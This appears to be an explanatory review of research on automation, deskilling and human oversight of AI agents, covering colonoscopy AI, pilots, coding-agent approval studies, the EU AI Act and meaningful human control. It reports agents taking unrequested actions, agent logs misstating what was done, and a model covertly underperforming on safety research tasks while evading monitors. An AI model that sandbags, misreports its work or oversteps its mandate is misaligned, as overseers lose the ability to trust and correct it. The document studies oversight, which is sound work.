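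After the AI was gone, the less experienced doctors' odds of finding polyps returned to their starting level, once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. The group's unadjusted figure stayed higher, but three of the seven doctors did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, and all three had found polyps less often than the group average from the start. Their smaller share of the work raised the group's figure. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to learn from the AI and stay better without it, but they found no sign of that.

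*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compares 2,356 patients examined in rooms with AI at a single Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023 with the same number examined in rooms without it. Unaided detection didn't decline over the three years. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the hospital introduced AI stayed good without it, and the weaker ones didn't change significantly.

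But the patients in the two kinds of room may have differed. The doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, a letter from February 2026, Okumura's team attributes the gap mainly to unmeasured differences between patients, because the cancers were so large that AI would hardly have mattered. The team also concedes that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in periods, patients and methods to support a firm conclusion.

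The Polish study found a decline, but two later publications, one with a stronger design, did not. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence about deskilling only in the Polish study, so anyone who relies on the review alone will think the case for deskilling is stronger than it is.

Disuse over a much longer period does seem to destroy skills. Scientific American's June 2026 report *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in which accountants who lost an automated accounting system after using it for more than a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The accountants had done little of this work themselves, whereas the Polish doctors still examined every patient.

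### Programmers learning with an assistant

People who learn a job with AI from the start may have no earlier skill to fall back on. In a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin at the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. As Scientific American reports, all of them could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers prompted a randomly chosen half to use an AI assistant as well. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had learned.

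The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. Those with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in the code. This matters for control because someone supervising AI-written code has to find its errors.

Because use of the assistant was assigned at random, this experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the before-and-after comparison in Poland. But it covered only one task, with a quiz immediately afterwards. Engineers who work with the same code for months might catch up, or they might keep asking the assistant and fall further behind.

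An engineer who asks an AI assistant why a piece of code works will probably learn more than one who pastes in the finished answer. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of the evidence, reports that Shen and Tamkin only observed how their 64 participants used the AI and didn't assign them different ways of using it. If the engineers who asked for explanations scored higher, they may already have been more curious or better programmers. To find out which habits protect learning, researchers would have to tell one group to ask for explanations and another to ask for code.

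Evidence from classrooms has a similar weakness. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that students score much higher on assignments where they can use AI than on supervised exams without it. Exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so AI may explain only part of the gap.

The less experienced Norwegian doctors fit the same pattern. They did better with AI but kept no measurable gain afterward, although they didn't get worse either. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, describes people who work this way as "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

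Surgical researchers studied the problem well before today's AI assistants. *Automation in Surgery* (Manzey, Luz, Mueller and colleagues, 2011) examined how *navigated control* affects the acquisition of surgical skills, as well as performance, workload and awareness. With older navigation tools, the surgeon has to hold a pointer to a spot to see its position on a screen. Navigated control tracks the instrument continuously and can stop it when it gets too close to something that must not be damaged.

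A trainee with navigated control still guides the instrument, while a programmer with an assistant can let it write all the code. If the involvement explanation is right, the trainee should learn more. The trainee faces a narrower risk, which is learning to cut until the machine stops rather than learning where to stop.

Software can also be built to teach. *Advancing Expertise Development Through Adaptive Human-AI Training* (2025), another review by Johnson, pooled 12 studies of training systems that adjust their help or the difficulty to the learner. Learners improved by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, with gains of 0.72 for novices and 0.32 for advanced learners. But few of the studies followed learners beyond the first training sessions, and most measured performance on the task, which can improve without much learning, as the coding experiment shows. The letter from Okumura's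 team cites a 2025 study by Orzeszko and colleagues, which reported that using AI early in training improved trainees' later colonoscopies.

### Is every lost skill worth keeping?

Some skills become obsolete. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon interviewed in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), used to worry that young doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

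This is a good argument against preserving every old skill, but it holds only if there is another way to deal with the failure. Casner's pilots may rarely need to navigate by radio beacon if a second computer can take over from the first. They will still need to recognise a faulty altimeter, because the autopilot may be following the same false reading. People need to keep the skills they rely on when the machine is wrong, and a safety plan that depends on human intervention has to list those skills.

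### How much practice, and how often?

The usual remedy is regular practice by hand. The evidence supports this in general, but it doesn't establish how many hours a month an airline or a hospital should require. Earlier reviews concluded that skills decay more the longer people go without using them. But *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills with a physical component, points out that those reviews drew on a modest number of studies, most of which covered short intervals. There is also some evidence that even small refreshers slow the loss of complex cognitive skills.

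Aviation rules limit how long pilots can go without flying, but not how long they can rely on automation. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots who haven't flown for almost two years are still allowed to fly by sight, as long as they carry no passengers. To fly on instruments, they can be inactive for no more than six months. An airline pilot who flies every week with the automation on never counts as inactive under these rules, however long it has been since they navigated by themselves.

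What pilots practise matters as well as how much. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to maintain their skills, but left the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep up instrument scanning, because the display still shows the pilot what to do. Flying this way gives even less practice in navigation. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better on the three failures than those who hadn't. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures, which would teach pilots to recognise those and little else.

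The colonoscopy studies don't fit a simple rule that unused skills fade. After AI was introduced in the Polish centres, doctors still did about 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more unaided practice than an airline would schedule for its pilots, yet their unaided detection fell. The Norwegian doctors used AI for a whole phase of their study and showed no clear loss afterwards. If the Polish decline was real, lack of practice probably didn't cause it, and more practice of the same kind might not have prevented it. If doctors instead became less careful when working without AI, they would need feedback on what they miss at those times.

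Adaptive automation could give people practice during ordinary work by handing tasks back at intervals. The ten-minute hand-back in the engine-monitoring experiment took up a ninth of the session. At that rate, one of Casner's pilots, flying 623 hours a year, would do about 69 hours of manual work on the task, which is probably plenty. But the experiment measured whether people noticed failures over roughly the next half hour, and nobody has shown that a year of such hand-backs preserves a skill.

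Hand-backs would also tend to come at the wrong time for learning. A sensible system gives work back when the pilot has attention to spare, usually in cruise, but the pilots' speed control was worst during a busy missed approach. Handing back navigation in bad weather just for practice would put passengers at risk. Casner and colleagues point out that computer-based simulators can maintain cognitive skills, and pilots can safely make mistakes in them. Hand-backs may be more useful for keeping pilots involved in the flight, and simulators for practising rare and difficult cases.

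Casner and colleagues also suggest that pilots monitor the automation more actively, for instance by working out the descent point themselves and comparing it with the computer's. This would give them practice on every flight without reducing the automation. If they kept their skills at full automation, that would be good evidence for the two-dimensional view. But the researchers doubt whether people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails. A trial could randomly assign pilots to active monitoring, monthly simulator sessions or their usual routine, and test them a year later on failures none of them had rehearsed.

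## AI agents: how much people let them do and how often they step in

An *AI agent* is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, running code or sending email. A user gives it a goal, and it may take dozens of steps before reporting back. The Idaho operators could hand over control of a small plant whose pumps and tanks they had learned to run, but someone using a coding agent can hand over the work of writing a whole program, including the decisions about how to build it. Users usually keep the authority to refuse a step or stop the agent, but it is harder to establish whether they notice when they should.

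### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

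So on average, experienced users both let agents do more and step in more often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have given up involvement but kept their capacity to intervene. On the two-dimensional view, good design allows this.

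The data can't confirm this. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the start from those who gave up after ten. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic points out. And an interruption is not the same as a caught mistake. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study measured

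interruption rate = turns interrupted / all turns

but capacity to intervene depends on

detection rate = failures caught / failures that occurred

Users can step in more often while catching a smaller share of the agent's failures, for instance if they take on harder work in which the agent fails more often.

Anthropic also reports that interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correcting, so the drop is weak evidence of how carefully the staff were watching. Among outside developers who build on Anthropic's models, 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both percentages are upper estimates, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement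 where there was none.

Counting interruptions also leaves out oversight that happens earlier. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers set limits in advance and plan with the agent, as well as monitoring it and reviewing the results. A developer who writes a careful plan may have little reason to interrupt.

### Taking part in the plan and in the steps

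An experiment can avoid self-selection by assigning people to different kinds of involvement. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six simulated everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card or booking flights. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans contained errors.

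| Tasks carried out correctly | No involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchanging currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip (correct plan, errors in the steps) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Involvement made no significant difference overall because its effects on different tasks cancelled out. The currency plan combined two transactions into one step, and only people who could edit the plan could separate them. In the trip task, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could correct this as it worked. But participants also made some correct plans wrong, as in the alarm task.

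People involved in both stages reported a higher workload, and He and colleagues paid them for ten minutes beyond the planned thirty. The extra control didn't make them better judges of the agent. Among people who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed plans. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old. A better agent would leave people fewer errors to fix and more correct plans to spoil, so involvement might help even less on routine tasks.

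People may get more from being involved if they can choose when to step in. An agent with a 3% chance of a mistake at each step completes 30 steps without a mistake only about 40% of the time (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40). A user who checks only at the end may have to redo nearly everything, while one who checks every ten steps never has to go back more than ten. Zhou, Roy and colleagues used a model of this trade-off to schedule checks during a task in *When Should Users Check?* (2025). In a test with 48 people, their schedule cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred it. The saving depends on people spotting the mistake when they check.

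### Approving a dangerous command

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Most single actions are harmless, so a high approval rate is reasonable in itself. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests because they were tired or in a hurry.

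To test how well such approval stops dangerous actions, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. An automatic check, in which a second model reviews each action, blocked 89.0% of them. The testers caught six that the automatic check let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

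Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. This looks like the decline in monitoring seen in cockpit simulations, but each tester met only one such command, so the two rates come from different people. The testers also had no projects of their own to protect, and the comparison of methods leaves out how often each one blocked harmless commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it then made the default on most of its plans. But the gap of 75 percentage points between methods is too large for these weaknesses alone to explain. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its experiment gives little reason to expect that a routine approval prompt would protect those systems.

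*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people are better protected when they write an agent's rules in advance. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group reviewed each action before it went ahead. A second reviewed only the actions a model had flagged, which included all seven. The third first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

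The group with rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed every action and 54% for those with the model's help. That group had set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask", and when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% for people who reviewed every action. Writing the rules didn't reliably save time over the day, and all three groups felt equally in control.

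Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Yan also added people to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the people with the most say over the agent stopped the fewest unrequested actions, which fits poorly with the idea that more authority brings more protection.

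### Better information for the reviewer

A person can also approve a harmful action because the request looks harmless. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and asks for permission to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so only the agent's earlier steps show that the file contains more than the totals.

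Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 people requests of this kind, with 20 on each of four displays. Half of the 960 requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
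| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

The design of the display clearly mattered, because the agent's autonomy was the same throughout and reviewers with the best display approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as those with the worst. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, organising the same facts around their consequence, may also have helped. After statistical adjustment, though, the interval for this 7.9-point difference runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

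The reviewers had an unusual advantage because half the requests they saw were unsafe. In ordinary work, perhaps one in a thousand would be. A reviewer who had the best display and behaved the same way would spend around nine hours on those thousand requests, refuse about 142 harmless ones, and have a three-in-four chance of stopping the unsafe one. Few people would keep that up. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking.

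Designers can reduce the number of permission prompts instead. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% drop in Claude Code's prompts when commands run in a sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits the damage they can do. People may then give the remaining prompts more attention, as long as the sandbox is set up correctly.

### Work that looks right

The approval studies are about single actions. Someone reviewing finished work has to search the whole result for a mistake, often with no sign that there is one.

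In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic tests. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they usually still rated their confidence in their solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Dhanorkar likewise found developers treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

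Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's usage data, because experienced agent users may interrupt more often without being better at finding the agents' mistakes.

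A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly since the failure. The second figure comes from only six people, so the test needs repeating. The pattern resembles the test-track results, in which half an hour of good driving by the car outweighed what drivers had learned about its limits.

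In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make it easier to review the work of an agent that uses a web browser to answer questions, such as how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Their new display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the evidence. Twelve people judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record of the agent's steps.

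Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, which is two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose only because they stopped rejecting correct ones. They found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. A sample of twelve people is too small to rule out a real improvement in detection. The rise in misplaced confidence is worrying for a display meant to improve oversight, though it is also uncertain, because its interval only just excludes zero.

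Supervising several agents at once should be harder still. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 12 people ran three tasks side by side and could step in at any time. On the aquarium question, ten of 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. The study had no group that supervised one task at a time, so we can't tell how much divided attention contributed.

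### Forty-five times as much code

These experiments involve a few tasks and take about an hour of a participant's time. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. An engineer who spent ten minutes a day reading new code in 2024 would need seven and a half hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed.

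Nobody is likely to read all the code. Engineers can review a sample, rely on tests or have another model check it, but each method lets through some code that no person has understood. Agents with almost the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. It was presumably harder to tell which of the first system's answers were wrong. People may therefore have more control over a machine whose failures are easier to recognise, even if it is no more accurate.

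### What the older experiments took for granted

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that the classical findings may not transfer to generative AI. Researchers established the lumberjack effect with trained operators in bounded domains. Generative AI takes over all four stages of a task at once, from gathering information to acting. Nearly a billion people use it without training, and its uses have no fixed limits. Pak and colleagues leave open whether the old effects will persist, grow stronger or change.

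The contrast in training is smaller than it sounds, because many of those trained operators were students with an hour or less of practice. The bounded domain matters more, because the Idaho plant had fixed limits and everyone knew what counted as a failure. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants often decided what they wanted as they went along. One asked for every tuna appetizer on a website, noticed that the agent had returned five out of six, and thought that was probably good enough. An experimenter can hardly measure how quickly participants recover from a failure if they don't consider it a failure.

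Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues see more continuity. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, they argue that people who lose productivity with generative AI are running into problems that human factors researchers have observed for over three decades. One of their examples is that automation often makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. The agent experiments support this general pattern, since people again approved what they should have questioned, were overconfident and grew less careful after a run of successes. But none of these experiments raised an agent's autonomy in steps while keeping the display the same, and then measured how well people coped with its failures, so they don't show whether the lumberjack effect occurs with AI agents or how large it is. The experiments are also short, while the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic.

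The older experiments assumed that the human could do the task unaided. Return-to-manual performance is a useful measure only if the person can do the job by hand, as the Idaho participants could. Someone who has never programmed can't take over from a coding agent, and a programmer who has lost the skill may be little better off. The person who never programmed had almost no capacity to intervene before the agent arrived, so the agent can't have reduced it. The risk is that such people are now responsible for software they could never have checked.

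The other assumption is that a failing machine does not hide its failure. Older systems sometimes masked a fault, as the Boeing 747's autopilot did with the failing engine, or gave wrong advice. But the students in the space-capsule simulation could call up separate readings that showed the diagnosis was false. An agent often both does the work and reports on it. When one of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants ordered food, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

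That mistake was presumably unintentional, but OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that a model did worse work on some tasks without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. Better displays won't help much against such behaviour if they rely on the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues' display uses a separate record of what the agent did, though the system that interprets the record missed about 11% of violations in their tests. An experiment could make both the agent's work and its report wrong, then compare reviewers who see only the report with reviewers who also see the independent record.

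## Meaningful human control: the standard and what the experiments imply for it

If an agent's false report leads an engineer to approve its work, the engineer still had the authority to reject it and may well be blamed for any damage. Whether that is fair depends on how much control the engineer had. People debating autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, faced the same question.

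### From weapons to tracking and tracing

Critics of autonomous weapons had three main objections. Machines might not be able to tell civilians from combatants, as the laws of war require. Letting a machine decide who dies might be wrong in principle. And after an unlawful killing, there might be nobody a court could fairly hold responsible. The campaign group Article 36 summed up these concerns by demanding that people keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force. The phrase won wide support, but nobody had said in detail what it required.

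Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to fill that gap in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if it came from their own way of deciding, and that way of deciding responds to reasons. A person with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go out and help a stranger but be unable to do it, so we don't blame them as we would someone who didn't care enough to go.

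Applied to machines, this gives two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible.

Tracking depends on what the system would do in other circumstances. Suppose a commander wants to attack a building only if there are no children inside. A drone that attacks the empty building has tracked this reason only if it would not have attacked with children inside. A good record doesn't prove that a system tracks the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but did it by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky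 in the snow a wolf.

Tracing can lead back to an earlier decision. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink. Similarly, pilots should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do their duty in an emergency. If the designers made that check impossible, the responsibility is theirs.

Neither condition requires anyone to do the task manually. The relevant reasons may be a legislator's, and the person who understands the system may be a designer far away. Some critics of autonomous weapons want a human to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't think control always requires this, although they agree that the robots of 2018 could not track the relevant reasons on a battlefield. They hold that high autonomy "can and should be combined with human control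 and responsibility".

This is close to the two-dimensional view, but it follows largely from how they define control. A system could meet both conditions even if the person on duty had no chance of recovering it from a failure, as long as a designer understood it and accepted responsibility. That seems fine for an elevator but is less reassuring for a system that may face situations its designer never imagined, because somebody then has to notice that it has stopped tracking human reasons.

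Tracing is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then no one both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. Giving commanders an official duty doesn't solve this. Before each use, they would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, whether it can follow the laws of war in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether their staff could switch it off in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do all this just because a procedure requires it.

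*Human-controllable AI* requires people to understand how the system makes its decisions. This is stricter than tracing, which requires only that they understand its abilities and likely effects. Tracing's requirement is more realistic for a large AI model. For example, someone can learn from tests that an agent sometimes misreports what it has bought without knowing which of its computations cause the errors.

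### Four design properties

Philosophical conditions don't specify what an engineer should build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties that a system of people and AI should have. One of their examples is software that scores job applicants' recorded interviews based on facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice.

1. The system has explicit limits, moral as well as technical, on where and how it may operate. The hiring software may be able to score any video, but the employer also has to decide which uses of it are acceptable.
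2. The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is doing what. Here, the employer, the applicants and the software should mean the same thing by "teamwork".
3. The people responsible for the system have both the ability and the authority to control it.
4. People can trace each effect of the system back to human decisions, and those who made the decisions knew they were responsible for them.

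The third property comes with a rule, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to handle, and should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to decide. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a driver who has the final say over an automated car but has lost awareness of the road or the skill to drive. A manager who approves software's hiring recommendations without properly assessing the applicants is in a similar position. The Idaho operators also had more authority than they could handle, since they had full authority over what to delegate but recovered slowly from faults.

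Engineers, designers and philosophers came up with the four properties by brainstorming. They illustrated the properties with hypothetical cases but didn't test them. They call shared control a promising way to keep ability and authority in balance, but when other researchers tested it in the steering experiment, drivers who shared the wheel with a strong motor strayed further from the lane centre once the motor stopped.

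### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. *Article 14* requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state.

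When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

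None of these duties applies yet. The first were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. An agent that writes ordinary business software would usually be outside both groups.

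The requirements secure different kinds of control.

| Requirement | Kind of control it secures |
|---|---|
| Tracking | None directly, since it concerns how the system behaves |
| Tracing | The understanding needed for capacity to intervene, though perhaps not in the person on duty |
| Moral and technical limits | Authority, exercised in advance |
| Compatible pictures of the task | Capacity to intervene |
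| Ability and authority to match responsibility | Authority and capacity to intervene |
| Links from effects to human decisions | None directly, but they show afterwards who used their authority |
| Article 14: understand, monitor, interpret, avoid over-reliance | Capacity to intervene |
| Article 14: disregard, override, reverse | Authority |
| Article 14: stop in a safe state | Authority, and capacity to intervene if the overseer acts in time |
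| Article 14: confirmation by two people | Involvement and authority |
| Article 26: competence, training, authority, support | Authority and some of what capacity to intervene depends on |

Only the two-person rule requires involvement. The others allow a machine to do nearly all the work, as long as the overseer understands it and can step in. If people understand a situation mainly by working on it, as some of the automation experiments suggest, an organisation may struggle to meet the requirements for understanding without giving overseers some of the work.

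An inspector can easily check that a stop button works, but not whether the overseer would press it in time.

### Can required oversight do harm?

Legally requiring human oversight can make matters worse if people can't do the overseeing. For example, a public agency might think an algorithm too unreliable to decide benefit claims on its own, but adopt it because an official will check each decision. If the official can't tell which decisions are wrong, the check gives claimants little protection, though it still lets the agency answer its critics and blame the official for mistakes.

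The experiments make this objection hard to dismiss. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, people approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. Organisations also may not check closely whether their overseers are effective. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

One reply is that the law could tie the duty to tested competence. Article 26 already mentions "necessary competence", and a regulator could ask for evidence of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest new systems of training and licensing for users, such as drivers of partly automated cars. But recent changes to the AI Act weaken a related duty. Organisations used to have to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation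 Timeline* explains that they now only have to support the development of that knowledge, and needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Training alone would be weak evidence of competence, so a licence would have to depend on what people do when the machine fails. On the Volvo test track, trained drivers did not hit the obstacle significantly less often than drivers who had only a written manual.

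The test would also need consequences. If too few overseers pass, the organisation should not be allowed to count them as a safeguard, and would have to make the system safe in some other way or not use it. That would meet much of the objection, because organisations could no longer justify a bad system by pointing to overseers who can't oversee it. They would still be tempted to set easy tests by using the same few familiar failures every year.

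### What the automation research leaves out

The Norwegian research council funded a review of adaptive automation as part of a project on meaningful human control. In *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023) searched for studies of automation and remote operation from the previous ten years and found 14 with empirical findings on adaptive automation. Six were about cars and five about aerospace.

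Across the 14 studies, overall performance tended to be better when the machine changed the level of automation, while awareness and trust tended to be higher when the operator did. These are general impressions, not pooled estimates, and Saghafian and colleagues warn that the findings are inconsistent. They cite a 2022 article by Calhoun, which concluded from direct comparisons that people performed better and felt less workload when they made the changes themselves.

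For meaningful human control, the gaps in this research matter more than the average results. Most research on the effects of automation is done under normal conditions, not during breakdowns. Saghafian and colleagues think organisations invest too little in training operators. None of the 14 studies explicitly considered the whole organisation around the operator, although tracing may depend on a manager or a designer. Research on meaningful human control covers those people, but has rarely measured whether any of them could deal with a failure.

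### A test for a waterworks

To measure capacity to intervene, a regulator could borrow methods from the automation experiments. Suppose an AI agent runs a town's waterworks. It controls the pumps and the dose of chlorine, and an operator on each shift supervises it. In a simulator, the examiners stage four failures:

- The agent stops responding.
- A faulty sensor reads too high, so the agent adds too little chlorine.
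- The agent enters an energy-saving mode, and the operator thinks it is still in its normal mode.
- The agent's log reports that it raised the dose when it didn't.

The plant determines the time limit. If poorly treated water reaches the first homes 40 minutes after the sensor fails, the operator has 40 minutes to notice the problem, find the cause and correct the dose.

Suppose 40 operators face the faulty sensor. Thirty-two notice that something is wrong, 16 of those identify the sensor, and 14 of those restore the right dose in time. The success rate is

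(32 / 40) × (16 / 32) × (14 / 16) = 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.875 = 0.35

Breaking the rate down shows where to improve the design. A perfect alarm would raise the first number to 1 but the success rate to only about 44%, if the other two numbers stayed the same. A second sensor that made the cause obvious could raise the success rate to 70%. The waterworks could then repeat the test with the second sensor to see whether operators do as well as predicted.

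The examiners would also test operators who have the same display but whose agent only recommends doses, to find out how the agent's autonomy affects the result. They would include shifts in which nothing goes wrong and count needless interventions, because an operator who constantly overrides the agent would catch many failures but could also spoil good decisions. They would analyse each operator's first failure separately.

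Surprise is the hardest part of an ordinary night shift to reproduce in a test. Airport security partly solves this with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans during normal work and records whether the screeners notice. A waterworks could similarly show the operator an occasional false reading, as long as the software cancelled any resulting change to the real dose.

The test would say more about the whole arrangement than about any one operator. With 40 operators, a result of 35% is compatible with a true rate between about 22% and 50%. To show with 95% confidence that a single operator succeeds at least 90% of the time, the examiners would need 29 successes in a row, because

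0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

No operator can be surprised 29 times, so a licence could screen out operators who clearly can't cope, but it couldn't certify that an individual is highly reliable.

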